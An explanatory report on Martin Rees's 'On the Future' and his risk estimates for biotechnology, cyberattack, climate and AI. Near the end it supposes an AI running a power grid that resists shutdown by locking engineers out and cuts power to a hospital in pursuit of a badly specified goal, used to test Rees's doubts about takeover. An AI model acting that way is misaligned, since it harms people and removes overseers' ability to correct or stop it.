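# Martin Rees's On the Future (2018) and its assessment of this century's catastrophic risks

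## The 2003 estimate and the book that returned to it

*On the Future: Prospects for Humanity* (2018) is a book by the British cosmologist Martin Rees about how science and technology may help or harm humanity in this century and beyond. Its subjects include nuclear war, climate change, engineered pathogens, cyberattack and artificial intelligence (AI). Rees had covered much of the same ground fifteen years earlier in a gloomier book. In it, he put the odds of civilisation surviving to 2100 at no better than even, an estimate that people have repeated ever since, often inaccurately.

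Rees made his name at Cambridge with work on quasars, black holes and the formation of galaxies. He was president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, from 2005 to 2010, and Astronomer Royal from 1995 to 2025. He also co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats that could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. This background doesn't make him an authority on viruses or nuclear strategy, and he doesn't claim to be one. In *Our Fragile Future*, an interview with Vision about the 2003 book, he said that he was writing as a "generally concerned scientist" and had tried to quote experts where he could.

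### The 2003 book and its reasoning

William Heinemann published the earlier book in Britain in May 2003 as *Our Final Century*, and Basic Books published it in the United States as *Our Final Hour*. Rees had wanted the title to end with a question mark, but the British publisher deleted it and the American one changed "Century" to "Hour", as Rees (2021) recalls in *On the Future*. The 228-page book grew out of lecture notes and articles.

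Rees lists the dangers in the prologue, which the bookseller eCampus reproduces. Asteroid impacts and volcanic supereruptions have always threatened life, but they are rare and no more likely now than they were for our ancestors. Humans have added environmental damage and nuclear weapons. Rees worries most about what might come next: engineered lethal airborne viruses, tiny machines that copy themselves out of control, and superintelligent computers. He also considers physics experiments that might set off a chain reaction and destroy the Earth. He thinks this is exceedingly unlikely, and raises it mainly to ask who should decide whether scientists may run a minute risk of an unlimited disaster.

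Rees bases his estimate partly on the Cold War. He reports that some experts thought the cumulative risk of all-out nuclear war in those decades was as high as 50%. Nobody can uninvent the weapons, a new standoff between great powers could arise, and a risk that looks modest in any one year adds up if it lasts.

A simple calculation, which is not Rees's own, shows how much that last point matters. If the yearly risk of catastrophe is a constant *p*, the chance of getting through *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Over the 97 years from 2003 to 2100, that chance is one half if *p* is about 0.7%. The experts' darker view of the Cold War, a cumulative risk of 50% over forty years, works out at about 1.7% a year. Anyone who accepts that view and expects the nuclear danger to average a little under half that level until 2100 is therefore already assuming about a 50% chance of catastrophe, even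 without any new technology.

Rees seems to have thought along these lines. In June 2003 he told *Newsweek* that he would make much the same assessment based on the nuclear threat alone, according to a copy of the interview that a forum member, ARTelevision (2003), posted under the title *Welcome to the World's Final Century!* But the result depends heavily on the assumed risk during the Cold War. If that cumulative risk was 10%, the same yearly danger, continued to 2100, would give a risk of about 23%. Nobody knows which starting figure is right, since the Cold War happened only once.

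The other part of the answer is that Rees expects advanced technology to give small groups, and eventually individuals, some of the power to destroy a civilisation that only a handful of leaders had in the twentieth century. They could cause a catastrophe by "error or terror", for example through an accident in a well-run laboratory or an attack by an embittered loner. He imagines a world in which millions of people could each set off a doomsday machine, but concedes that it might be too unstable ever to come about. In the nearer term, he forecast that some individuals would be able, perhaps within a decade, to trigger events as bad as the worst terrorist attacks of the time.

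That is far short of the end of civilisation, so Rees's argument relies on repeated attacks. In an essay for *Times Higher Education* that accompanied the book's publication, he argued that the media would amplify the psychological and economic impact of each attack, as would the knowledge that nobody could prevent the next one. Eventually disruption might become so pervasive that "society corrodes and regresses". This argument explains how an organised society might break down even if no single event killed a large share of humanity, but it gives little reason to expect that everyone would die.

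The prologue does not combine these strands into a calculation, and Rees has never claimed to have made one. In *The Energy Challenge*, an essay on clean energy, Rees (2007) wrote that he had "guessed" the figure. When Hulme (2017) asked him for the basis of the calculation in an interview, *X-Risks and Human Destiny*, Rees answered that "we can't really calculate it". An early review in the Independent, *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, had already described the number as eye-catching but mostly guesswork. That seems right. The figure is the considered opinion of a well-informed person and should carry about as much weight as such opinions usually do. Rees found that many colleagues thought a catastrophe even more likely than he did, but they were guessing too, so their views do little to confirm his.

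### Fifty-fifty for what?

Rees puts the odds at "no better than fifty-fifty" that "our present civilisation" will last until the end of the century. This is an upper limit on the chance of survival, so the implied risk is 50% or more. The estimate concerns the survival of our present civilisation, not of the human species.

Many readers have missed the second point. In January 2019 *The Economist* wrote that Rees had put "the risk of human extinction by 2100" at around 50%, and CSER, Rees's own centre, reproduced the passage on its website. Online encyclopaedia entries on Rees and on the 2003 book also give a 50% chance of extinction. The mistake dates from the book's publication. The Hay Festival (2003) advertised Rees's talk on *Our Final Century* by saying that "our species" had only an even chance of survival, and Basic Books (2003) gave "humanity" the same odds in its description of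 *Our Final Hour*. Others read the sentence correctly. Tickell (2003), in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, quoted it accurately but disagreed with it because he had more faith in human ingenuity and good sense. Illing (2018), in *Vox interviews Martin Rees*, also applied the odds to civilisation.

The covers probably added to the confusion. The philosopher A. C. Grayling, in *Apocalypse Now*, reviewed the book under the subtitle *Will The Human Race Survive the Twenty-First Century?*, and Tickell's copy bore the words *The 50-50 Threat to Humanity's Survival*. Rees's prose is also partly to blame. Within a few lines of the famous sentence, he warns that technology could foreclose life's "human and posthuman future" (posthumans being genetically altered or wholly electronic successors to humans) and imagines a near eternity containing "nothing but base matter". He presents these outcomes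 as conceivable and gives them no probability, but a hasty reader could easily assume that the 50% applies to them.

In this report, extinction means the death of every human being, and civilisational collapse means the end of present organised society, which many people could survive. A setback, Rees's own word, is a severe and possibly global disruption from which society may recover. Existential risk, the subject of CSER's work, covers extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's potential. A collapse from which the survivors never rebuilt would therefore be an existential catastrophe even if millions of people lived through it.

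Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that collapse has a 50% chance of happening this century, and that 2% of collapses end in extinction. The chance of extinction by that route is then

0.50 × 0.02 = 0.01, or 1%.

A disaster could in principle kill everyone without society collapsing first, which might add something to this. But a person can accept the 2003 estimate and still think extinction very unlikely. Getting *The Economist*'s figure from a 50% chance of collapse alone requires assuming that every collapse kills everybody. Rees didn't assume that, and he writes in the 2018 book that he "didn't think we'd wipe ourselves out".

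The distinction also matters when comparing Rees with other forecasters. In the University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, puts the chance that humanity does not get through the next hundred years at about one in six. Ord's figure is for existential catastrophe, a far worse outcome than the end of our present civilisation. Although his estimate is only a third of Rees's, on the invented numbers above Ord would be much more pessimistic than Rees about extinction.

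In the 2003 prologue, where he gives the estimate, Rees does not define what would count as civilisation failing to survive. He names no death toll, no length of time without working government, and no test for telling a transformed civilisation from one that has ended. This gap matters because he also expects nations to "have drastically realigned" by mid-century and people to live very differently. Presumably he does not mean those changes by the end of civilisation, but he leaves the reader to infer this.

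His interviews fill part of the gap. Rees told *Newsweek* that the 50% was the risk of "a severe setback to civilization" and added: "We won't be wiped out." In an interview with Vision, he described a setback "as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war", the closest he comes to a threshold. In 2007 he wrote of a "disastrous setback". Nearly ten years after the book appeared, he told io9 that the odds were "about the same" and that he was concerned about something that would significantly set civilisation back. In 2017 he put the risk of a "very severe setback" at 50% or more.

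These answers all rule out extinction as the meaning of the number, but they also change the claim from the end of civilisation to a setback. A society can survive a terrible setback, as much of Europe did in the 1940s, so a 50% chance of one is a weaker forecast than a 50% chance that civilisation ends. If, again with invented numbers, half of all such setbacks lead to collapse, a 50% chance of a setback means a 25% chance of collapse. If 2% of collapses then end in extinction, the chance of extinction by that route drops to 0.5%. Rees appears to treat the two versions as the same. When Vision asked about the odds of survival, he replied that he meant the "survival of civilization", then immediately returned to the comparison with nuclear war. The setback version is probably the better guide to his view, given how often he has repeated it, though it differs from what he wrote in 2003.

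### The 2018 book

Princeton University Press published *On the Future* in October 2018. It is another short book, listed at 260 pages by Foreword Reviews, with the main text ending on page 228. It has a brief introduction and five chapters. The first, "Deep in the Anthropocene", covers nuclear weapons, damage to ecosystems, climate change and clean energy. (The Anthropocene is some geologists' name for the present era, in which human activity dominates the planet.) The second, "Humanity's Future on Earth", covers biotechnology, cybertechnology, robots, jobs and AI. The third is about space travel, posthumans and alien life, and the fourth is about the limits of science. The last discusses the duties of scientists and the need for stronger international institutions.

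The book gives less space to existential risk than some readers may expect. The two chapters on earthly dangers and opportunities fill about half of the main text, and the section headed "Truly Existential Risks?" takes up about a dozen pages. That heading kept its question mark, whereas the publisher of Rees's 2003 book removed the one he had put in the title.

Rees wrote for the general public. Princeton University Press recommends the book to anyone who wants to understand the issues that will shape humanity's future, and reviewers mostly found it easy to read. In the original preface, translated in Fri Tanke's Swedish edition, *Om framtiden*, Rees singles out young people, who can expect to live to the end of the century. He admits there that even experts forecast badly, but he forecasts anyway, with the modest aim of improving public and political discussion of long-term trends.

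Like its predecessor, the book came out of talks. Rees says that its themes developed through lectures to varied audiences, including the Reith Lectures, an annual BBC radio series, which he gave in 2010 and published as *From Here to Infinity*. His account of the Cuban missile crisis, with his student vigils and President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of war were between one in three and even, follows an essay he wrote for the New Statesman (2014) almost phrase by phrase. In both the 2003 and 2018 books, Rees asks what aliens would make of the Earth if they had watched it change slowly for billions of years and then, suddenly, very fast, and he quotes a lecture that H. G. Wells gave in 1902. The 2018 book is therefore best read as the latest version of a case that Rees had been making for years, rather than as a fresh calculation. When he recalls the earlier book in his opening chapter,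 he leaves out the number and says only that he thought "we'd be lucky to avoid devastating breakdowns".

The 2021 paperback adds a much longer preface about COVID-19, in which Rees argues that modern societies may be more fragile than medieval ones. European villages kept functioning after the Black Death killed half their people, whereas a modern country faces serious disruption once its hospitals are overwhelmed, which can happen before 1% of the population has died. He cites estimates that the pandemic would cost more than $20 trillion over five years, and asks whether it would not have been prudent to spend several hundred billion preparing for such risks.

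The new preface also describes setbacks more clearly than the 2003 prologue does. Rees writes that a societal or ecological collapse would be a "truly global setback" that might be temporary, or might spread so devastatingly that the survivors could never rebuild a civilisation at the present level. The second outcome would be an existential catastrophe without extinction, and Rees gives no odds for it. The copyright page lists only the preface as new in 2021, so the chapters give his assessment as of 2018, before the pandemic.

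## Biotechnology, cyberattack and climate: the arguments for a dangerous century

Rees sorts the dangers of this century into two classes. The first is the damage that almost everyone contributes to, as a growing population that wants more energy and resources warms the climate and harms ecosystems over decades. The second is the harm that a few people could do with powerful technology, by error or by design, possibly within days. Rees described both classes to the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, shortly before the book came out. Nuclear war, which mattered so much to the 2003 estimate, doesn't fit neatly into either class, because a handful of leaders could start one but only a state can build the arsenal.

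### Harm done by a few

Rees told the Carnegie Council that small groups worry him most, particularly in biotechnology, which he ranks well above AI as a threat. His argument has five premises:

1. Biotechnology and cyberattack, unlike nuclear weapons, need no large or conspicuous facilities.
2. The necessary skills are spreading.
3. Sooner or later, someone who has them will make a serious mistake or intend serious harm.
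4. Nobody can enforce rules against this worldwide.
5. The world is so interconnected that the damage could spread globally.

In *Some Thoughts on 2050 and Beyond* (2019), a lecture to the American Philosophical Society, Rees contrasts the atomic bomb with biotechnology. Building a bomb requires large, special-purpose plants, which makes regulation feasible, while biotechnology uses small equipment that also has innocent purposes. As for the skills, Rees described amateur biohacking as "almost a student recreation" in *Martin Rees on the Prospects for Humanity* (2018), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview.

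In 1975, leading molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed which genetic experiments to avoid. Rees doubts that scientists can repeat this success, because researchers now work all over the world and under commercial pressure. He expects global rules to be no easier to enforce than drug or tax laws. "Whatever can be done will be done by someone, somewhere," he said in a 2019 lecture. Damage from misused technology could then spread because modern life depends on networks such as power grids, air traffic control, international finance and just-in-time delivery. Aircraft can carry an infection around the world in days, and social media can spread panic even faster.

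Rees's main example is a set of influenza studies that became public in 2011 and 2012. They were gain-of-function experiments, which give a pathogen new abilities, such as easier transmission. Groups in the Netherlands and Wisconsin altered the H5N1 virus and, by Rees's account, found it surprisingly easy to make it both more virulent and more transmissible. Supporters wanted to anticipate natural mutations so that vaccines would be ready in time. Critics thought the danger of an accidental escape or a deliberate release outweighed this benefit. Rees (2021) recounts in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* that the American government stopped funding these experiments in 2014 and relaxed the ban in 2017. In 2018 a team in Edmonton, Canada, reported that it had synthesised the extinct horsepox virus, which implied that somebody could also synthesise smallpox.

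These experiments show that scientists can make a dangerous virus more dangerous, and that others may then learn how from the published work. But trained researchers did the work openly in established laboratories, so the experiments don't show that someone working alone in a garage could do the same. Nor do they show that rules are unenforceable. The United States withdrew its own funding for a few years and then restored it, which is a different problem from failing to catch people who break the law.

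A small team that got into a power grid's control systems could cut off electricity to a large region without building anything. Water pumps, fuel stations, card payments and eventually hospitals would begin to fail, and the harm would grow each day the power stayed off. But a blackout stops at the edge of the connected grid, and engineers can start repairing it at once, whereas a virus reproduces and can cross any border that an infected person crosses. A long outage could be a severe setback, but to cause civilisational collapse, attackers would probably have to disable many grids at once and do damage that takes months to repair.

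### Who would do it, and who could

Rees concedes that governments avoid biological weapons because they can't predict where a pathogen will spread or whom it will kill, and he thinks the same unpredictability would inhibit terrorists with well-defined aims. This rules out most of the organisations with the money and staff to make such a weapon. Unpredictability does little to deter cyberattacks, since an attacker can aim malicious software at one country's grid and expect to spare its own.

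That leaves accidents and people who don't care whom they kill. Rees's "worst nightmare" is someone who thinks there are too many humans on the planet and has the expertise to act on that belief. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that such a person would succeed. He argues that few people want senseless destruction, and fewer still have the ability and discipline to engineer a pathogen. One person working alone rarely achieves a technological feat, and mishaps, incompetence, defections and surveillance tend to derail complicated plots. Rees replies that even one success is too many if the damage spreads globally.

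Both points are sound, and a rough calculation shows where the disagreement lies. The yearly risk is roughly the number of people with the necessary skills, multiplied by the fraction of them who make an attempt that year and by the probability that an attempt succeeds. Suppose, with invented values, that 100,000 people have the skills, each has a one-in-a-million chance of making an attempt in a given year, and one attempt in ten succeeds. The risk is then about 1% a year, or about 56% between 2018 and 2100. If only one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the risk over the same period falls to less than 1%. Nobody knows any of these three numbers to within a factor of ten, so Rees and Pinker can agree about human nature and still reach very different conclusions.

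Given this calculation, Rees also seems to give up on regulation too quickly. Drug laws fail to stop drug use, but they make drugs harder to get. If imperfect rules kept the means of attack from nine in ten of the would-be attackers in the first example, the risk up to 2100 would drop from 56% to about 8%. That would be a great improvement, though still an alarming risk.

Accidents are easier to regulate than attacks because they mostly happen in laboratories that keep dangerous pathogens. There are many hundreds of these laboratories, but inspectors can find most of them. In 2007 a leak from the Pirbright laboratory in Surrey caused a serious outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in British livestock. Rees and Pinker both favour tighter security and independent monitoring at laboratories that study lethal pathogens, a sensible policy that depends on such rules working at least some of the time.

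One experiment has directly tested whether the skills are spreading. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions. Everyone could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers to block dangerous requests.

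Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Other results showed signs of a modest benefit. 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at growing human cells, against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the AI group did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI lowered the chance, to 2.62. They had planned the trial expecting far more people to finish, so it could easily have missed a real effect on the core tasks.

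For Rees's argument, the high failure rate matters more than the small difference between the groups. More than nine in ten of these novices failed to complete the core tasks, even though the researchers had supplied the laboratory and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, presumably because handwork is easier to learn by watching. However, Rees fears a loner who already has expertise, and the trial did not include such people. The AI models are also out of date, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

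More recent judgements are less comforting. A system card is an AI developer's report on a new model's abilities and safety. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. With some uncertainty, the company did not think the model could replace the rare experts whose scarcity holds back the development of novel weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, Anthropic also treats that model as able to help make known weapons but not to replace the experts needed for novel ones.

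Anthropic assessed what its models can do, whereas Hong and colleagues measured what beginners achieved in the lab with models more than a year older, so both could easily be right. The distinction between known and novel weapons matters for Rees because the pathogen he fears most would kill a large share of its victims, spread as easily as a cold and go unnoticed for a long time before anyone fell ill. No known pathogen fits that description, so making one would presumably take the expertise that Anthropic thinks its models can't yet replace. A rebuilt smallpox virus would be a known weapon, but it would still be very dangerous.

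The people to worry about may not be beginners. In September 2026 Anthropic said that it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). This is far from proof that anyone planned an attack, but it fits Rees's concern about trained people better than his remarks about student hobbyists. Anthropic saw no indication that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive cyber capabilities, though an attacker may not need novel methods against a badly defended grid.

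### What covid-19 tested

In the 2018 podcast, Rees predicted that a plague affecting "even 1%" of Americans would bring "complete social breakdown", because patients would overwhelm the hospitals and people would not accept being denied a treatment they knew existed. If "affecting" means infecting, covid-19 proved him wrong. Well over 1% of Americans caught it in 2020. Some hospitals ran out of room, and schools and businesses closed for months, but shops went on selling food, the government functioned and the country held a presidential election.

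Rees may have meant something narrower. In the 2019 lecture, as in the 2021 preface, the 1% refers to deaths rather than infections, and he thought "serious unrest" could begin before that many people had died. This version was a better forecast, since covid-19 filled hospitals while killing well under 1% of Americans. But serious unrest is much less severe than complete social breakdown. The pandemic is good evidence that rich societies can absorb a larger shock than Rees supposed in 2018. It is weaker evidence of how they would cope with a disease that killed a third of its victims, because nurses, lorry drivers and power-station staff might then reasonably refuse to go to work.

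Covid-19 also complicated a bet between Rees and Pinker. Rees had predicted that a single incident of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period beginning by the end of 2020. Pinker accepted the bet in 2017 on the Long Bets website, with a stake of $400 and the winnings going to charity. Hennessy's *Sir Martin Rees and His Thousand-Dollar Bet* quotes an earlier version from the 2003 book, in which Rees staked $1,000 that such an event would have killed a million people by 2020. The later wording was easier for Rees to satisfy, since casualties normally include the sick and injured as well as the dead.

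Pinker argued that people see pessimists as serious and optimists as complacent, which distorts the odds they give. He added that doomsday predictions have a poor record, and that any specific, extreme kind of event that has never happened before is unlikely. Rees thought that the long decline in violence and disease, which Pinker had documented in two books, could breed false confidence, because a rare disaster can wipe out many years of gradual gains, as it can in investing.

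The pandemic easily passed a million casualties, but the bet's wording excluded natural outbreaks, so the outcome depended on where the virus came from. In January 2021 most experts thought it had jumped from animals to humans, which would have made Pinker the winner. Neither man thought this ruled out a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and they agreed to wait. The Star's commentary *The next global disaster is on its way, and we aren’t ready* (2021) declared that Rees had already won, citing 1.8 million deaths in 2020, although the death toll doesn't show where the virus came from.

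In 2022 the two men agreed on a rule. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two public health agencies from a list of eleven had stated that a laboratory origin was more likely than not, as the science writer Matt Ridley reported in the *Spectator*. Pinker (2024) explains in *Betting men*, a letter to the magazine, that they relied on a question from the forecasting website Metaculus, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020). The question resolved to "No", so Pinker won under the agreed rule.

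Pinker won the bet even though he put the probability of a laboratory origin at 0.6 and Rees told Ridley that the odds had tilted towards one. Ridley, who argues for a leak, had expected Pinker to win because he thought no agency would commit itself. Pinker accepts that winning does not resolve the scientific question. The result is therefore very weak evidence of how dangerous biotechnology is. Even proof of a leak would support only part of Rees's argument, because it would mean that professionals at a large, well-known institute had made a mistake, not that a lone attacker had succeeded with ordinary equipment.

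### Climate, discounting and insurance

Climate change is one of the dangers that people cause collectively. Rees told the Future of Life Institute that he does not consider it an existential risk, but he thinks unchecked emissions could cause catastrophic warming later this century. That warming could set off changes lasting far longer, such as the melting of Greenland's ice cap. Poor countries would suffer most, although rich ones have caused most of the problem.

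In Rees's view, people who accept the science still disagree about policy mainly because they value the future differently. Economists use a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which they mark down future costs and benefits against present ones. At a rate *r*, damage of *D* dollars in *t* years counts today as

*D* / (1 + *r*)ᵗ.

At a discount rate of 5% a year, $1 trillion of climate damage in 2100 has a 2018 value of about $18 billion. At 1%, it has a value of about $442 billion, or 24 times as much. A government that compares these figures with the cost of cutting emissions may reject a policy at the higher rate and accept it at the lower one, even if its assumptions about the climate are the same.

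Rees says that a 5% discount rate gives no weight to anything after about 2050. This is an exaggeration, since a dollar of damage in 2050 still counts as 21 cents, though one in 2100 counts as less than 2 cents. He mentions the Danish campaigner Bjørn Lomborg, who uses a standard rate and concludes that helping the world's poor now should take priority over climate change. Rees considers this conclusion consistent with the rate, but rejects the rate itself. He thinks we should care as much about the prospects of a baby born today as about those of people now middle-aged, and shouldn't "discriminate on grounds of date of birth".

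Rees's objection is a good one, but it addresses only one reason for discounting. Economists often write the discount rate as *r* = *δ* + *ηg*, where *δ* is the discount applied to something just because it is in the future, *g* is the growth of income per person, and *η* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Rees's objection applies to *δ*. Someone who sets *δ* at zero, and so treats every generation alike, might still expect incomes to grow by 2% a year and think that a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. The rate is then 2%, and the trillion dollars of damage counts as about $197 billion. Lomborg's position therefore doesn't depend entirely on caring less about people born later.

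The best reply is that severe warming might stop the growth on which this reasoning depends. If our descendants turn out poorer than we are, *g* is negative and harm to them should count for more. This is why Rees's case for insurance is stronger than his complaint about discrimination. He wants people to cut emissions now to reduce the risk of the worst outcomes, just as householders pay a premium to insure against a fire that probably won't happen because they could not easily bear the loss. He credits this argument to the economists Nicholas Stern and Martin Weitzman. He also points out that governments already apply a discount rate of practically zero to radioactive waste, requiring repositories to contain it for at least 10,000 years.

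In the book, Rees asks readers to imagine that an asteroid has a 10% chance of hitting the Earth in 2100. He doubts that anyone would suggest leaving the problem to later generations with better technology. Ariel Conn, who interviewed him for the podcast, thought people would do that, and Rees conceded she might be right. He also acknowledged that an asteroid strike would be sudden and easy to picture, with a fairly clear response, whereas climate damage arrives gradually and there are many competing ways to limit it. Even so, anyone who would pay to deflect the asteroid can't object to climate spending merely because the benefits are eighty years away.

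Rees also wants scientists to study geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, before anyone is desperate enough to try it. One method would be to put particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. He expects the politics to be dreadful because countries would disagree about the target temperature. Early research could show which methods make sense, and might also discourage politicians from counting on a quick fix. Some critics worry that it would instead weaken the will to cut emissions. But not studying geoengineering would be dangerous too, because Rees thinks a single nation, or perhaps even a single company, could afford to change the climate for everyone.

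## What Rees says about AI risk and timelines

### Decisions, data and jobs

Rees's most immediate worries about AI concern its everyday use by courts, banks, hospitals and large companies. He described them in a February 2019 address at the House of Lords that drew on the book. Engineers can't always trace a bug in an AI system. If such a system sends someone to prison, recommends surgery for them or gives them a poor credit rating, Rees thinks that person should be able to learn the reasons and contest them. He would be uneasy about leaving these decisions to an algorithm even if its decisions were better on average than people's.

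In *On the Future by Rees*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objects that opaque algorithms already determine credit ratings and many medical choices. They do, but this only shows that the problem is older than Rees implies. It is harder to explain why anyone should prefer a human judge who makes more mistakes. One reason is that people can correct the mistakes they can find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a parole board gets 200 of 1,000 cases wrong and an algorithm gets 100 wrong. If prisoners can see the board's reasons, and appeals correct 60% of its errors, 80 wrong decisions remain. If nobody can tell which of the algorithm's decisions are wrong, all 100 stand. But if appeals corrected fewer than half of the board's errors, the algorithm would do better, so Rees's position depends on how well appeals work.

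In 2022, Rees suggested on the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Black Holes, Alien Life, Dark Matter, and the Big Bang* that doctors should use machines to help read lung scans, but that a human should make the final decision. A machine, he said, can study far more scans than a radiologist sees in a lifetime.

Rees also worries about who will hold the records of everyone's movements, health and spending. He expects "a multinational quasi-monopoly" to manage them, and thinks these records are already shifting power from governments to global companies. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he had imagined a "hyper computer" that could let its controller dominate international finance and strategy. That danger comes from the machine's owners and doesn't depend on the machine having goals of its own.

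In the 2019 address, Rees asked whether people would be happy for a stranger on a train to identify them by facial recognition, or for a machine to write emails that seemed to come from them. He also asked what would happen once fake videos became so convincing that no one could trust visual evidence. He was right to raise this early, since cheap software can now make such videos.

Rees expects machines to take over much of manufacturing and retail distribution, along with routine legal work, accountancy, coding, medical diagnosis and even some surgery. He expects plumbing and gardening to be among the hardest jobs to automate. He proposes taxing the big companies that use robots and spending the money on secure, well-paid posts for carers, teaching assistants and gardeners in public parks. People could then leave warehouses and call centres for work in which being human is an advantage.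 He prefers this to a universal income because he thinks it is better for people to do useful work than to receive a handout.

A million posts at $40,000 each would cost $40 billion a year, which a large, rich country could afford. Collecting the money may be harder, because the plan relies on taxing multinational companies, and Rees himself often cites tax laws as an example of rules that nobody can enforce worldwide.

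The plan would also do little for poor countries. Rees told the Future of Life Institute that robots allow companies to bring manufacturing back to rich countries. African countries may therefore be unable to grow by offering cheaper labour, as several East Asian economies did. They would lose the factory jobs without gaining many robot-owning companies to tax. Rees wants rich countries to subsidise these countries' development, partly because he fears that lasting inequality will lead to conflict and mass migration.

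### The expectation of slow progress

An AI takeover means machines gaining control over human affairs against human wishes. In the 2018 interview, Rees said he expected the machines' takeover to be "rather slower" than many enthusiasts supposed, and that "we should worry far more about bio threats than about AI". He ranked the two risks but gave no probability of catastrophe for either.

Rees has largely kept to this view. Describing his 2022 book, *If Science Is to Save Us*, to Fridman, he listed climate, biosafety and cyber safety among its main subjects and didn't mention AI. After the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who is much more worried about the technology, won a Nobel Prize in 2024, Rees told the podcast Keen On America that he was "very skeptical" about AI takeover. He was more concerned that electricity grids and the internet might fail, through attack or malfunction, and that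 society could collapse within "two or three days". His own statements don't support an interviewer's podcast notice on the website of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which says he considers AI one of the foremost existential risks.

In early 2020, on the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast *Mindscape*, Rees explained why he expected AI to progress slowly. He had heard that Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, couldn't determine whether a shoebox was bigger than Mount Everest. It could handle words but had no concept of the outside world. Computers learn from millions of examples, but people act so slowly by a computer's standards that learning by watching them would be "like us watching trees grow". Robots were also clumsier than children at moving chess pieces. He added that technologies often level off. The jumbo jet came fifty years after the first transatlantic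 flight in 1919, and airlines were still flying jumbo jets fifty years later.

Rees's argument about learning from people has aged worst. Developers didn't need to make computers watch people in real time, because people had already written an enormous amount about what they do and why. Language models trained on that text can easily answer the shoebox question and many much harder ones. The comparison with aviation is also weaker than it looks. Rees says a technology stalls when nobody has a good economic reason to take it further, and companies plainly think they have one for improving AI. His point about clumsy robots is fair, but a system that works entirely through computers could do a lot of harm without being able to handle physical objects.

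Rees was too pessimistic about driverless cars as well. In 2018 he could imagine them in controlled environments and special motorway lanes, but he thought fear of hacking would hold them back elsewhere. He said "it's not clear that we will ever accept a driverless car" on an ordinary road in a traditional city. About six years later, in 2024, Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the general public in San Francisco. Many cities still have no such service, and a serious hack could still turn people against it.

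Rees did much better on scientific calculation. String theory, a proposed unified theory of physics, allows a huge variety of structures in ten or eleven dimensions. In Undark's *On Humanity’s Tenuous Future*, an interview about the book, Rees suggested that working out the theory's predictions might be "far beyond human powers" but possible for AI. He told Carroll that if a machine produced the correct masses of known particles, physicists would have reason to trust the theory even if nobody could follow the calculation, though they would miss the moment of insight that makes science satisfying.

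There is now a close parallel in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, found with the company's AI, Claude, is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Reading it at one line per second, without sleeping, would take more than six months. Lean's own community certified the proof the day after its release, as the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

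This is the situation Rees foresaw, in which people have excellent reason to accept a result that no human has worked through. But the proof settles a question in mathematics rather than testing a theory of nature, which would also require a comparison with measurements. Human understanding may also catch up sooner than Rees feared. A version of only 76,000 lines appeared five days after the original release, and Michael Rubinstein (2026) confirmed it by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

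Rees told Carroll that ten-dimensional geometry was a "less remote goal" for computers than understanding human behaviour. But AI systems learned to hold a sensible conversation several years before they helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Rees underestimated how soon machines would acquire the broad abilities that make takeover worth worrying about, which is a good reason to give less weight to his expectation that takeover will come slowly.

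### Aggression and badly chosen goals

Rees has another reason for doubting an AI takeover, which doesn't depend on timing. He gave it to the Future of Life Institute in a few sentences, and it amounts to this:

1. Evolution favoured intelligence in our ancestors, but it also favoured aggression, because they had to compete to survive.
2. Machines develop by "intelligent design", not through a struggle for survival.
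3. Machines could therefore become more intelligent without becoming more aggressive.

This is a good reply to anyone who expects intelligent machines to want power simply because intelligent apes do. But to conclude that a takeover is unlikely, Rees must also assume that machines would have to be aggressive to take control or do great harm. His interviewer, Ariel Conn, immediately challenged this assumption by asking about an extremely competent AI that people had programmed badly.

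Suppose engineers tell an AI system that runs a power grid to minimise the number of homes without electricity. It might cut off a hospital to keep homes supplied, because a hospital doesn't count as a home. If the system predicts that the engineers will respond by shutting it down, and that more homes will then lose power, locking them out would also help it meet the target. It could do all this simply by being good at pursuing a badly specified goal, without any anger, rivalry or love of power.

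Rees didn't answer Conn's question. He said that people deserve an explanation when an algorithm denies them credit or sends them to prison, and then turned to driverless cars. His point bears on the question, because an unexplained decision can hide a badly chosen goal, but a right to an explanation is little help against a system that its operators can no longer control.

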